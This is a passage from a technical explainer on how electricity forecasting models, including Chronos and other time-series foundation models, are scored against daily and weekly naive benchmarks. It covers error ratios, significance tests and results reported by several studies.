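In *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, ChandraMohan K (2026) measured this effect directly on eight hourly load series: three zones of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, three Portuguese meters, the Australian state of Victoria and a French household. The study tested two of Amazon's foundation models, Chronos-Bolt and the newer Chronos-2, without further training. The models received up to 2,048 hours of past load and no weather data, and forecast either the next day or the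 next week.

ChandraMohan K split a year of each series into four windows. Each window has 42 days for choosing a reference, a one-week break, and 42 days for testing, with a new forecast starting every hour. The household's data had too many gaps in two of the windows, leaving 30 cases for each horizon and 60 in total.

In every case, ChandraMohan K compared the same model forecasts with both the weekly rule and whichever of four candidates had the lowest MAE in the 42 days before the gap. The candidates were the daily, weekly and hybrid rules, and a blend with α chosen in steps of 0.05. All four use only values available at the forecast origin. For a forecast of the next week, the daily rule repeats the last 24 hours seven times.

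The gain is the percentage by which the model's MAE is below the reference's. To judge how certain each win was, ChandraMohan K repeatedly resampled the test period in one-week blocks and again in two-week blocks. A win counts as clear only if the 95% intervals for both block lengths favour the model and there is enough data.

| Horizon and model | Clear wins over weekly rule | Clear wins over selected reference | Median gain over weekly rule | Median gain over selected reference |
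|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, Chronos-Bolt | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| One day, Chronos-2 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| One week, Chronos-Bolt | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| One week, Chronos-2 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

One day ahead, Bolt's median gain halves but Bolt loses only one clear win, presumably because the remaining gains are still large compared with week-to-week variation. A week ahead, the gains are smaller to begin with, and Bolt loses a third of its clear wins even though its median gain falls by only about five percentage points.

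In Tetouan's Zone 3, in the last quarter of 2017, the weekly rule had an MAE of 921.0, the selected reference 607.4, Bolt 543.8 and Chronos-2 523.3. Bolt's error was 41.0% lower than the weekly rule's but only 10.5% lower than the selected reference's. For Chronos-2, the gain fell from 43.2% to 13.8%. Bolt's MAE was 377 units below the weekly rule's, but the selected reference, which only copies past load, was already 314 units below it.

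Changing the benchmark doesn't change how the models rank, as Lago and colleagues argue. Chronos-2's error in Zone 3 is about 4% below Bolt's, whichever benchmark's error both are divided by. Across the study, Chronos-2 had the lower MAE in 29 of the 30 day-ahead cases and 24 of the 30 week-ahead cases. But only 15 of those day-ahead differences and 12 of the week-ahead ones were clear, so a ranking can be uncertain even if it is the same under every benchmark.

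Choosing the reference on earlier data doesn't guarantee a harder test. In Zone 1 in the same quarter, the selected reference had an MAE of 865.8 and the weekly rule 814.0, so the models looked better against the selected reference than they would have against the weekly rule. For forecasts a week ahead, the selected reference was more accurate than the weekly rule in 21 cases, less accurate in five and equally accurate in four. When it replaced the weekly rule, Bolt lost eight clear wins at that horizon and gained one.

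Percentage gains are unreliable when the weekly rule's error is zero or close to it, as it was for one of the Portuguese meters. In 99.4% of the hours of 2014, that meter's reading was exactly the same as a week earlier. Any model with even a small error then has a very large negative gain, or an undefined one if the weekly rule's error is exactly zero. ChandraMohan K kept the meter in the counts, reported it separately and left the undefined values out of the medians.

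ChandraMohan K also trained ridge regressions and LightGBM models on each series. Excluding the nearly constant meter, whichever of the two did better on validation data was less accurate than the selected reference in 19 of 26 cases a day ahead and 22 of 26 a week ahead. These models were tuned over few settings and mostly trained on only 28 or 84 days of forecast origins, so the results are weak evidence of what a carefully built local model could do.

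ChandraMohan K lists several other limits of the study. The eight series come from only four collections, and some are related. The forecasts overlap so much that a 42-day test contains only about five independent weeks. The last quarter, which supplies both Tetouan examples, had already served as a pilot, and ChandraMohan K designed the four-window study after seeing the pilot's results. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so some clear wins could be due to chance. Both models belong to the same family, and their training data may have included the Portuguese meters.

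That last possibility casts more doubt on the Chronos models' accuracy than on the effect of changing the reference. If Bolt had been trained on some of the data, its error would be too low in both comparisons, but the gap between the weekly rule and the selected reference would not change.

A researcher can avoid most of the problem by reporting the MAE of both the daily and weekly rules over the test period, which takes a few lines of code. Readers can then calculate the gain over either one, though they would need the individual forecasts to check how certain that gain is. If there is room for only one, the weekly rule is the safer choice for national load. For day-ahead prices, the EnergyBench results and Ziel and Weron's experience with the hybrid rule suggest that a benchmark is too easy to beat if it never uses yesterday's prices.

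## How is a model scored against a naive forecast?

Suppose a model also forecast the invented Wednesday from the first table and missed by 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1 euros. Its MAE is 2.0 euros, against 3.8 for the daily rule. Researchers usually turn a pair like this into a single number. One of several methods uses the naive forecast's errors from the training period, the past data used to fit the model, so the table below adds invented prices for Monday.

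| Hour | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday (outcome) | Model's forecast for Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| 8 | 74 | 78 | 84 | 81 |
| 13 | 45 | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| 19 | 96 | 98 | 104 | 101 |
| 24 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 |

Monday and Tuesday are the training period, and Wednesday is the test period. The daily rule's training errors are the differences between Monday's and Tuesday's prices, which are 3, 4, 15, 2 and 1 euros. The MAE is therefore 5.0 euros.

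### Four scores for the same forecast

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Relative MAE (rMAE) | model's test MAE ÷ naive test MAE | 2.0 / 3.8 = 0.53 |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | model's test MAE ÷ naive training MAE | 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.40 |
| Theil's U | model's test RMSE ÷ naive test RMSE | 2.19 / 4.31 = 0.51 |
| Skill score | 1 − (model's test error ÷ naive test error) | 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 |

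RMSE is the root-mean-square error. For a training period of T observations and a cycle of m, the denominator of MASE is

(1/(T − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t − m)|, summed from t = m + 1 to T.

In this small table T is 10 and m is 5.

A model beat the naive forecast if its rMAE or Theil's U is below 1 or its skill score is above zero, but a MASE below 1 doesn't guarantee this. The daily rule's own MASE on Wednesday is 3.8/5.0, or 0.76, because Wednesday was easier to forecast than Tuesday. A model with an MAE of 4.5 euros on Wednesday would have a MASE of 0.90 and still lose to the rule.

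Theil's U squares the errors, so large misses count for more. Lago and colleagues prefer absolute errors for electricity, since a trader's costs and profits usually grow in proportion to the price error, not its square. Theil's U is also easy to confuse with U1, a second statistic listed in Real Statistics' *time series forecast error*, a guide to forecasting in spreadsheets. U1 always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the RMSE by the combined size of the prices and the forecasts, so it is tiny for almost any sensible forecast. On the invented Wednesday, it is 0.016 for the model and 0.032 for the daily rule, which copies Tuesday's prices. Someone who mistook 0.032 for the usual Theil's U would think the daily rule had removed 97% of the naive error.

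Skill scores have a similar problem. The formula works with any measure of error, so a percentage improvement means little unless the researcher says which measure they used. Meteorologists often use the mean squared error, which would give the model a skill score of 1 − 4.8/18.6, or 74%, instead of 47%.

### For and against MASE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* because the measures in common use at the time could break down on ordinary data. Percentage errors divide by the actual value, so they are infinite if a shop sells nothing in a month. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) noted in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* that percentage errors are also lopsided, because a sales forecast can't be more than 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage. Other measures divide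 each error by the naive forecast's error for the same observation, which is zero whenever a value repeats.

Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple forecasting methods to three real series: one from a forecasting competition, Disney's monthly stock returns, and monthly sales of a lubricant. Of the measures they compared, only MASE gave usable numbers for all three. Its denominator is an average over the whole training period, so it is zero only if every value in that period equals the one before it (or, in the seasonal version, the value one cycle earlier). This makes MASE practical for very short tests, where the naive forecast might be exactly right by chance.

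Lago and colleagues agree that MASE fixes the problems with percentage errors, but they consider it unsuitable for electricity prices, mainly because its denominator depends on the training data. Suppose two models have the same MAE of 4 euros over the same test year. The naive forecast's MAE was 5 euros over the 12 months used to fit one model and 8 euros over the four years used to fit the other. The MASEs are 0.80 and 0.50, although the models are equally accurate.

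If the forecaster refits a model every day on the most recent data, the denominator changes daily too. Some forecasts have no single training period. For example, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) averaged forecasts from regressions fitted to the latest 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*.

Researchers could avoid this problem by agreeing on one past period for scaling every model, but the score would still depend on how much prices changed during that period. In the table, 15 of the 25 euros of training error come from hour 13. If Monday's price for that hour had been 30 euros instead of 45, the training MAE would have been 2.0, and the same forecasts for the same Wednesday would have had a MASE of 1.00 instead of 0.40. Their rMAE would have stayed at 0.53.

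For this reason, Lago and colleagues recommend always reporting rMAE for electricity prices. A crisis during the test period still affects rMAE by inflating its denominator, but the model and the naive forecast are scored over the same period.

### How ratios mislead

Any of these ratios can become extremely large when the denominator is close to zero, as happened with the nearly constant Portuguese meter. One remedy is to limit the ratios. In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) count any error ratio above 100 as 100 and any below 0.01 as 0.01.

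Averaging ratios over several series can mislead even when none of them is extreme. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) gives the example of a model that halves the naive error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the naive forecast is better. Scoring the naive forecast against the model instead gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, so the mean is again 1.25 and the model now looks better. The arithmetic mean favours whichever forecast is in the denominator, because halving an error lowers the ratio by 0.5 while doubling it raises the ratio by 1. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, which indicates a tie.

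Davydenko and Fildes also show how much the choice of measure can matter. They studied monthly demand forecasts for 412 products of a household-goods manufacturer, whose managers often adjusted the forecasts from the company's statistical software. The mean absolute percentage error of the forecasts they changed rose from 48% to 57%, which suggests that the adjustments did harm. But the adjustments reduced the error by 10% when measured by the geometric mean of the ratios of the adjusted forecasts' MAE to the software's. Months with very low demand dominated the percentage errors, because even a modest miss in those months is a huge percentage of demand.

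A geometric mean ignores the size of the series. If a model cuts the MAE from 10 euros to 5 in one market and raises it from 2 to 4 in another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, even though the total error has fallen by a quarter. A company that trades equal volumes in both markets would want that model.

The third mistake is to divide by the error of a plain naive forecast when the data are seasonal. On the invented Wednesday, the plain naive forecast had an MAE of 23.0 euros, so the daily rule has a skill score of 83% against it without any model. Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of naive forecast in *IND-Eval*, a benchmark of industrial data. On electricity meters, the plain naive forecast's error was 2.05 times the seasonal one's. That figure is a geometric mean over eight tasks, including two on daily and weekly totals where the two forecasts are identical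 by design. On the other six, the ratio must average about 2.6, so copying the previous day would have a skill score of over 60% against the plain naive forecast.

MASE can have the opposite problem and make a good forecast look bad. The original version divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the average absolute change from one observation to the next. Electricity prices at 6 and 7 p.m. are usually close, so this denominator can be small. A day-ahead forecast is therefore measured against repeating the previous hour's price, which no day-ahead bidder could have done.

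### Telling a win from luck

Beating the naive forecast on one Wednesday is little evidence that a model is better. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it works with any forecasting method.

The first step is to subtract the model's error from the naive forecast's error on each day. On Wednesday the difference is 3.8 − 2.0, or 1.8 euros. Suppose that over eight days the differences are 1.8, −0.6, 2.4, 0.9, −1.1, 3.0, 0.2 and 1.4, so the model wins six times and loses twice. The mean difference is 1.0 euro. The standard deviation is 1.43 euros, and dividing it by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.507 euros, which measures how far the mean might be off by chance. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

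DM = 1.0 / 0.507 = 1.97

If the two forecasts were equally accurate in the long run, a statistic above 1.64 would turn up only about 5% of the time, so a researcher would normally call this win significant. (The 1.64 comes from the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation with only eight days.)

The simple standard error assumes that the differences on different days are uncorrelated. This is doubtful with the daily rule, because a one-day price spike spoils two forecasts in a row. If the differences have a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days and none between days further apart, the variance of the mean is about 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as large. The standard error rises to 0.64 euros and the statistic falls to 1.56, which is no longer significant. With the weekly rule, the correlation to check is between days a week apart.

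Treating every hour as separate evidence is a worse mistake. A day-ahead forecaster predicts all 24 prices at once from the same information, so an unexpected cold front can make all of them less accurate. If the differences for any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.5, the 8,760 hours in a year carry about as much information as 700 independent ones, and a test that ignores the correlation makes the standard error about 3.5 times too small.

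Lago and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. A researcher can add up the errors for each day and run one test on the daily totals, as in the example, or run a separate test for each of the 24 hours and count the hours in which the model is significantly more accurate. The hourly tests give more detail, but if the forecasts are equally accurate, about one of the 24 tests will still come out significant at the 5% level by chance.

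Overlapping forecasts, such as ChandraMohan K's hourly forecasts of the next week's load, cause the same problem because consecutive forecasts share almost all their target hours.

Many studies of electricity prices have used just four test weeks, one for each season. Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least a year of data, because researchers could pick weeks that suit their model. Even randomly chosen weeks may not represent their season, since one winter week can be windy and the next calm. Four weeks will also probably miss rare events, such as several power stations closing for maintenance at once.

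A short test can miss a real gain. Suppose a model is truly 0.3 euros a day better than the naive forecast, and the daily differences are independent with a standard deviation of 2 euros. If the sample mean matches the true gain, the test statistic is 0.79 after 28 days and 2.87 after 365 days. Over two years, even a trivial gain of 0.13 euros a day would be significant, so the size of the gain matters as well as the test result.

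The Diebold-Mariano test gives the same result with MAE, MASE or rMAE, provided that both forecasts use the same denominator, because dividing every daily difference by a constant changes the mean and the standard error by the same factor. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, ran 10,000 simulations and found that the test statistic followed the normal distribution for absolute, squared and scaled errors. Its distribution was far from normal for percentage errors and for errors divided one by one by those of a random walk, so the 1.64 threshold doesn't apply to those measures.

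### What the Giacomini-White test adds

A model that is no better than the naive forecast on average can still be useful at times a forecaster could identify in advance. Suppose windy and calm spells are equally common, and a model beats the daily rule by 2 euros a day in windy spells but loses by the same amount in calm ones. The mean difference is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test detects no difference in average accuracy.

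The Giacomini-White test looks for this kind of pattern by fitting a regression to the daily differences. Write Δ(d) for the naive forecast's error minus the model's error on day d:

Δ(d) = a + b·Δ(d − 1) + noise

If windy spells last several days, a win for the model yesterday makes another win likely today, so b is positive. The Diebold-Mariano test is the same regression without the b term. A researcher can also add other information known the day before, such as a wind forecast. In this example, a significant result would mean that a forecaster could gain by switching between the model and the rule, not that the model is more accurate overall.

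According to Lago and colleagues, the Giacomini-White test also accounts for the uncertainty in a model's estimated coefficients. In effect, it compares two complete procedures, including the length of the training window and any noise that fitting adds. It can handle models that contain the naive rule as a special case, but only if the training window has a fixed length.

### Turning a copied price into a range

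A naive forecast is a single copied price, whereas many newer models forecast a distribution of possible prices. To compare the two, a researcher has to give the naive forecast a distribution as well.

Marcjasz and colleagues did this by resampling the hybrid rule's past errors. For hour 19 on the invented Wednesday, the rule copies Tuesday's 98 euros. If past prices for that hour differed from the rule's forecasts by −12, −5, 0, 6 and 14 euros, adding these errors to 98 gives possible prices of 86, 93, 98, 104 and 112. With four years of past errors and many random draws, the simulated prices form a distribution from which the researcher can read any percentile.

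The usual score for such a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when the distribution is narrow and close to the outcome. Marcjasz and colleagues approximated it by averaging the scores of 99 percentiles. If the forecast for the 90th percentile is 100 euros, a price of 110 gives a score of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a price of 90 gives only 0.1 × 10 = 1, because prices should usually be below that percentile.

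The test covered 554 days of German day-ahead prices up to the end of 2020. The naive distribution had a CRPS of 3.585 and the best neural network tested had 1.299, for a skill score of 64%. On this scale, a forecast that puts all its weight on a single price scores half its absolute error. The hybrid rule's MAE was 9.336 euros, so the copied price alone would have scored about 4.67. Adding past errors therefore improved the naive score by nearly a quarter.

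The naive forecast had the most reliable intervals of all the methods. A 90% interval should contain the price 90% of the time, and a standard statistical test found no significant departure from that for 23 of the 24 hours, compared with 13 for the network with the lowest CRPS. The naive intervals have accurate coverage because they come from the rule's own past errors, but they are also very wide. Coverage alone doesn't penalize width, so a forecaster judged only on coverage could score well with vague forecasts.

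Resampling in this way also ignores what kind of day it is, because the errors for Monday's week-old copies and Wednesday's day-old copies come from the same pool. If the week-old copies are less accurate, the interval will be too narrow on Mondays and too wide on Wednesdays. Haugland and colleagues instead use symmetric intervals around the copied value, which are simpler but can't reflect that an upward price spike may be much larger than a typical fall.

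### Why leaderboards give the seasonal naive forecast a score of 1

Public leaderboards compare foundation models on data from many fields, so they need a common scale. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) divided each model's score by the seasonal naive forecast's score on each of 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. *t₀* (2026), which introduces a newer forecasting model, describes the procedure for mean absolute scaled error (MASE). The evaluator divides the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE for each combination, then takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios. The seasonal naive forecast therefore scores 1. In *This Time is Different*, Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) also divided MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE, using data from monitoring computer systems.

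Dividing twice largely settles the argument between MASE and rMAE. For a single series with training error a, the ratio is

(MAE_model / a) ÷ (MAE_naive / a) = MAE_model / MAE_naive

which is the rMAE. When a dataset contains many series, the training errors don't cancel completely. They act as weights, which stop the series with the largest numbers from dominating the score.

Shchur and colleagues instead report a skill score, on which the seasonal naive forecast scores 0. The most accurate model they tested, Chronos-2, had a skill score of 35.5% for point forecasts, equivalent to an average ratio of 0.645. They also resample the 100 tasks 1,000 times to check how much a difference between two models depends on the choice of tasks. When a model crashes on a task, they give it the seasonal naive forecast's score. This is reasonable, but it helps a model that would have scored worse than the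 seasonal naive forecast on that task.

A model can beat the seasonal naive forecast on average and still lose to it on many tasks. Haugland and colleagues trained one model on simulated data and tested it on 54 of the GIFT-Eval tasks. Its average ratio was 0.794, but it beat the naive forecast on only 43 tasks. Another version had an average ratio of 1.137, worse than the naive forecast, but still beat it on 21.

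A model's skill score also depends on which naive forecast is the baseline. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same skill-score formula as Shchur and colleagues, but its baseline is the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. In the original GIFT-Eval results for transport data, the plain naive forecast's CRPS was 2.29 times the seasonal one's, so a model that only matched the seasonal naive forecast would have a skill score of 56% against the plain one.

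A seasonal naive forecast may not capture the seasonal pattern, because leaderboards often set the cycle length m automatically from the frequency of the data. For daily electricity totals, IND-Eval keeps GIFT-Eval's setting of m = 1, so its seasonal naive forecast predicts that Monday's consumption will equal Sunday's. A score below 1 on such a task may show only that a model has learned the difference between weekdays and weekends.

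## How often do models beat it in electricity forecasting?

For day-ahead prices, carefully built models that use forecasts of load and renewable output consistently beat the weekly rule, typically with about half its error. Models that use only past prices win less often, and several foundation models have lost to the daily rule. For load, the result depends more on how much history the model has and how many consumers the series combines.

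### Prices, with forecasts of load and renewables

Lago and colleagues tested models on five day-ahead markets: Germany, the Nordic countries, France, Belgium and an Illinois zone of the American PJM market. Each test covered 104 weeks between January 2015 and December 2018, before the energy crisis.

Lago and colleagues compared two kinds of model. The first is a linear regression for each hour with 247 possible inputs: all 24 prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, two sets of day-ahead forecasts, and the day of the week. It is fitted with the LASSO, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The second is a neural network that predicts all 24 prices at once. They refitted both models every day and averaged four versions of each into an ensemble.

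The table shows each ensemble's rMAE. The weekly rule's error, in euros per megawatt-hour (dollars for PJM), is a model's MAE divided by its rMAE.

| Market | Covariates | Weekly rule's MAE | Regression ensemble | Network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Load; wind and solar | 9.1 | 0.433 | 0.374 |
| Nordic countries | Load; wind | 4.1 | 0.420 | 0.407 |
| PJM (Illinois zone) | Load in the zone and the whole system | 6.3 | 0.476 | 0.452 |
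| France | Load; total generation | 7.3 | 0.543 | 0.527 |
| Belgium | French load; French generation | 10.2 | 0.604 | 0.578 |

The network ensemble's error was 42% to 63% lower than the weekly rule's. Even the least accurate single model, a regression fitted to 56 days of Belgian data, had an rMAE of 0.682. That model had more than four possible inputs per day of data, so an ordinary regression would have had no unique solution. The penalty on coefficients kept the estimation error small enough for the model to beat the weekly rule.

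The network had its lowest ratios in the two markets with wind forecasts, which fits the earlier argument that wind changes too much from day to day for a copied price to capture it. But the markets also differ in how often prices spike, among other ways. Spikes were very common in Belgium and rarer in Germany. Lago and colleagues also didn't report results for the same models without covariates.

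Using the weekly rule as the benchmark probably made the models look a little better, because Ziel and Weron found the hybrid rule more accurate on their price series. If the hybrid's error had been 20% below the weekly rule's in Belgium, the network's error there would have been 0.72 times the benchmark's instead of 0.578 times, which is still lower but not close to half.

### Prices, with one week of history and nothing else

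In *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 versions of six foundation models on 2024 day-ahead prices in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. Each model received only the previous week's prices, with no covariates. For comparison, they also refitted several statistical and machine-learning models every day on the latest 12 weeks of prices, again without covariates.

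The daily rule had a lower MAE and RMSE than the weekly rule across the five countries. In Germany, none of the five Chronos-T5 foundation models, the first generation of Amazon's Chronos family, significantly beat the daily rule. The largest beat all the naive forecasts in Austria but did not beat the daily rule in the other four countries.

The later Chronos-Bolt models did much better, and three of the four sizes were among the most accurate foundation models in the study. But larger models weren't always more accurate. Google's TimesFM did worse with 500 million parameters than with 200 million.

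MSTL, a statistical method that splits past prices into a slowly changing level, a daily pattern and a weekly pattern, then projects each one forward, was the most consistent performer. Hornek and colleagues conclude that no foundation model significantly outperformed it, although they report that Chronos-Bolt Small did so in France. They used a 10% significance threshold, so one win among dozens of comparisons could easily be luck.

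MSTL combines the daily and weekly patterns that the two copying rules use separately, and averages them over several weeks. A foundation model that beats both rules may therefore be little more accurate than a simple decomposition.

In another of their results, changing the error measure reversed the ranking: the plain naive forecast beat the daily rule by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). Their version of SMAPE divides the absolute error by the sum of the absolute forecast and the absolute outcome. Suppose the price is 40 euros, the daily rule copies a price of zero from a sunny afternoon, and the plain naive forecast copies 80 euros from the previous night. Both miss by 40 euros, but the daily rule's SMAPE is 100% and the plain naive forecast's is 33%. Forecasts close to zero are therefore risky under SMAPE, which may explain the reversal.

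### How much are the covariates worth?

Fan, Wei and Mei (2026), in *Market-Information-Aware Gated-LoRA of Foundation Models*, tested foundation models with and without market data on the same days. This comes closer to measuring the value of covariates than comparing the results of Lago and colleagues with those of Hornek and colleagues, which also differ in models, years and amounts of history. Fan, Wei and Mei used quarter-hourly prices from four Chinese provinces and made 83 day-ahead forecasts for each province. The models received the previous seven days of data and had not been trained on the province they were forecasting.

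One version of Chronos-2 also received forecasts of load, wind and solar output. A second received those forecasts and other information that market participants have before the auction, such as power station maintenance, reserve capacity and planned flows between provinces. The table shows MAEs.

| Forecast | Guangdong | Liaoning | Shandong | Shanxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 48.98 | 305.29 | 95.14 | 133.73 | 145.78 |
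| Plain naive | 68.03 | 257.76 | 113.85 | 133.71 | 143.34 |
| Moirai | 54.22 | 259.84 | 99.62 | 134.86 | 137.13 |
| Chronos-Large | 42.56 | 257.23 | 102.82 | 115.80 | 129.60 |
| TimesFM | 43.85 | 261.96 | 83.04 | 102.62 | 122.87 |
| Chronos-2 with load, wind and solar | 41.93 | 174.01 | 56.78 | 72.31 | 86.25 |
| Chronos-2 with all market data | 37.30 | 155.00 | 56.88 | 69.25 | 79.60 |

Without market data, the three foundation models had average errors 6 to 16% below the daily rule's. Salesforce's Moirai had larger errors than the rule in Guangdong, Shandong and Shanxi, as did Chronos-Large in Shandong. With all the market data, Chronos-2 beat the rule in every province, and its average error was 45% lower.

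Liaoning has a large influence on those averages because its prices are so volatile. If each province counts equally, using the geometric mean of the error ratios, the gain over the daily rule is 41% for Chronos-2 with all market data and 15% for TimesFM. In Liaoning, the plain naive forecast was more accurate than the daily rule, Moirai, and TimesFM, and Chronos-Large beat it by only 0.2%.

Models that Fan and colleagues trained on each province's own data didn't reliably beat the daily rule either. LightGBM and XGBoost, a similar method based on decision trees, lost to it in Guangdong and Shandong. Two neural networks, PatchTST and iTransformer, lost in Guangdong, though PatchTST lost by a tiny margin.

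Chronos-2 is newer than the other foundation models in the table, so some of its advantage might come from the model itself. Fan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include Chronos-2 with prices alone. In that comparison, adding the extra market data to the load, wind and solar forecasts reduced the error by 11% in Guangdong and Liaoning and by 4% in Shanxi, but did not reduce it in Shandong.

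In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) ran Chronos-2 with and without covariates on 54 energy datasets. They divided each RMSE by the average absolute value of the series. The table gives the median of this scaled error for several categories.

| Data | Chronos-2, past values only | Chronos-2 with covariates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar output | 0.562 | 0.347 | −38% |
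| Power grid flows | 0.441 | 0.379 | −14% |
| Market prices | 0.331 | 0.308 | −7% |
| Country and industrial load | 0.041 | 0.038 | −7% |
| Household load | 0.785 | 0.791 | +1% |

Using only past values, TimesFM had a median error of 0.334 on market prices, almost the same as Chronos-2's. So the difference between TimesFM and Chronos-2 in the Chinese markets is probably due mostly to the market data and only a little to the newer model.

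Covariates reduced the price error by only 7% in FETS, probably because they were mainly weather forecasts and calendar information. To predict a price from those, a model has to estimate how much power wind turbines will produce and how this compares with demand. The Chinese data already included forecasts of load and of wind and solar output.

Extra inputs, or covariates, can also make forecasts worse if a model doesn't use them well. When Obermeier and colleagues gave TimesFM covariates, its median error rose from 0.334 to 0.432 on market prices and from 0.037 to 0.106 on country and industrial load.

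A test of covariates is fair only if a forecaster could have had the same information before the deadline. When their data contained several versions of the same supply or demand figure, Fan and colleagues used the earliest one. Obermeier and colleagues used only weather forecasts issued at least nine hours before the forecast origin.

### Texas load and the length of history

*Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) tested how much past load a model needs to beat the weekly rule. The data cover hourly demand on the grid that serves about 90% of the load in Texas. Each model forecast the next 24 hours using between 24 and 2,048 hours of history and no covariates.

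Four of the models were foundation models: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and IBM's TinyTimeMixer. The other two were Prophet, a forecasting tool that Facebook developed for business data, and SARIMA, a version of ARIMA with a seasonal cycle. Simeone refitted both to the available history before every forecast. The table shows the models' MASE scores.

| Forecast | 24 hours of history | 168 hours | 336 hours | 512 hours | 2,048 hours |
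|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rule | 0.591 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.712 | 0.749 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.334 | 0.315 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.659 | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Moirai-2 | 1.304 | 0.534 | 0.467 | 0.423 | 0.307 |
| TinyTimeMixer | 5.73 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Prophet | over 74 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| SARIMA | 15.1 | 2.35 | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

With one day of history, only Chronos-Bolt beat the weekly rule, by 7%. With one week, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2 also beat it, and with 512 hours (about three weeks), every model did. Prophet and SARIMA had to estimate the daily pattern from scratch each time, which they can't do well from a single day of data. The Chronos models needed less local history because they had learned during pretraining what such patterns usually look like.

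The 24-hour comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the weekly rule copied load from seven days earlier, which was not in the models' input. A model's loss to the rule therefore mostly shows how useful the missing week of data is.

These scores are also a real example of the problem with MASE. Simeone treats a score below 1 as an improvement on the weekly rule, but the rule itself scored between 0.591 and 0.749. Chronos-2 scored 0.659 with 24 hours of history and Prophet scored 0.78 with 336 hours, yet both did worse than the rule.

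The weekly rule's error score rises as the history gets longer, even though copying last week should give the same forecast each time. This is probably because the score divides the forecast error by the training error, which changes with the length of the history. Simeone's headline result, a 47% reduction in error, matches a comparison of Chronos-Bolt's score with 2,048 hours of history and the weekly rule's score with 24 hours. If both scores use 2,048 hours, the reduction is 58% for Chronos-Bolt, 55% for Chronos-2 and 59% for Moirai-2.

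Each score averages only 21 daily forecasts, seven each from one summer, one winter and the early pandemic. Those are enough to show that very short histories are a serious handicap, but too few to rank the three best models.

### A university building

Vasulkar and colleagues had a much longer record for their building in Delft. Their fitted models used the previous 365 days of data, and TimesFM 3.0 could use as much. Over 57 test days in February and March 2024, all nine models beat both copying rules.

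The weekly rule's MAE was 35.27 kilowatt-hours, slightly lower than the daily rule's 37.57. The least accurate model, an LSTM neural network, had an error 13% below the weekly rule's. XGBoost's error was 36% below it, and TimesFM 3.0 with covariates had an error 43% below it. Resampling the test days gave a 95% interval of 8.4 to 17.7 kilowatt-hours for XGBoost's advantage over the weekly rule, so that advantage is fairly reliable. The difference between XGBoost and TimesFM was too uncertain to say which was better.

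Vasulkar and colleagues also ran TimesFM with covariates over 566 days, including the summer, and its error was again 43% below the weekly rule's. They had chosen its settings using data from part of that period, so the test was not fully independent.

Covariates barely changed TimesFM's overall error, even though the main test used observed weather, which a real forecaster wouldn't have had. They did help on holidays, lowering the RMSE from 53.74 to 39.47 kilowatt-hours. This building's electricity use seems to depend heavily on its timetable. A year of past load already contains the usual weekly routine, so the calendar helps on the days when that routine changes.

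### Why households differ from regions

In FETS, Chronos-2 with covariates had a median error of 0.038 on country and industrial load and 0.791 on household load. The typical household error was thus about four fifths of average consumption. When Obermeier and colleagues added household profiles together, the error fell steadily as the group grew.

FETS doesn't show how often models beat the seasonal naive forecast, because it doesn't include one. The simplest methods it compares are XGBoost and random forests, both based on decision trees. Beating XGBoost doesn't necessarily mean beating the naive forecast, since XGBoost was much more accurate than the weekly rule in the Delft building but less accurate than the daily rule in two of the Chinese markets.

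A simple calculation shows why aggregation matters. Suppose a household's electricity use differs from its normal level for two reasons. The first is personal, such as when people cook or do the laundry. The variation this causes has a standard deviation of 100% of average use and is unrelated between households and between days. The second is the weather, which affects every household equally and causes variation with a standard deviation of 10% of average use and a day-to-day correlation of 0.7.

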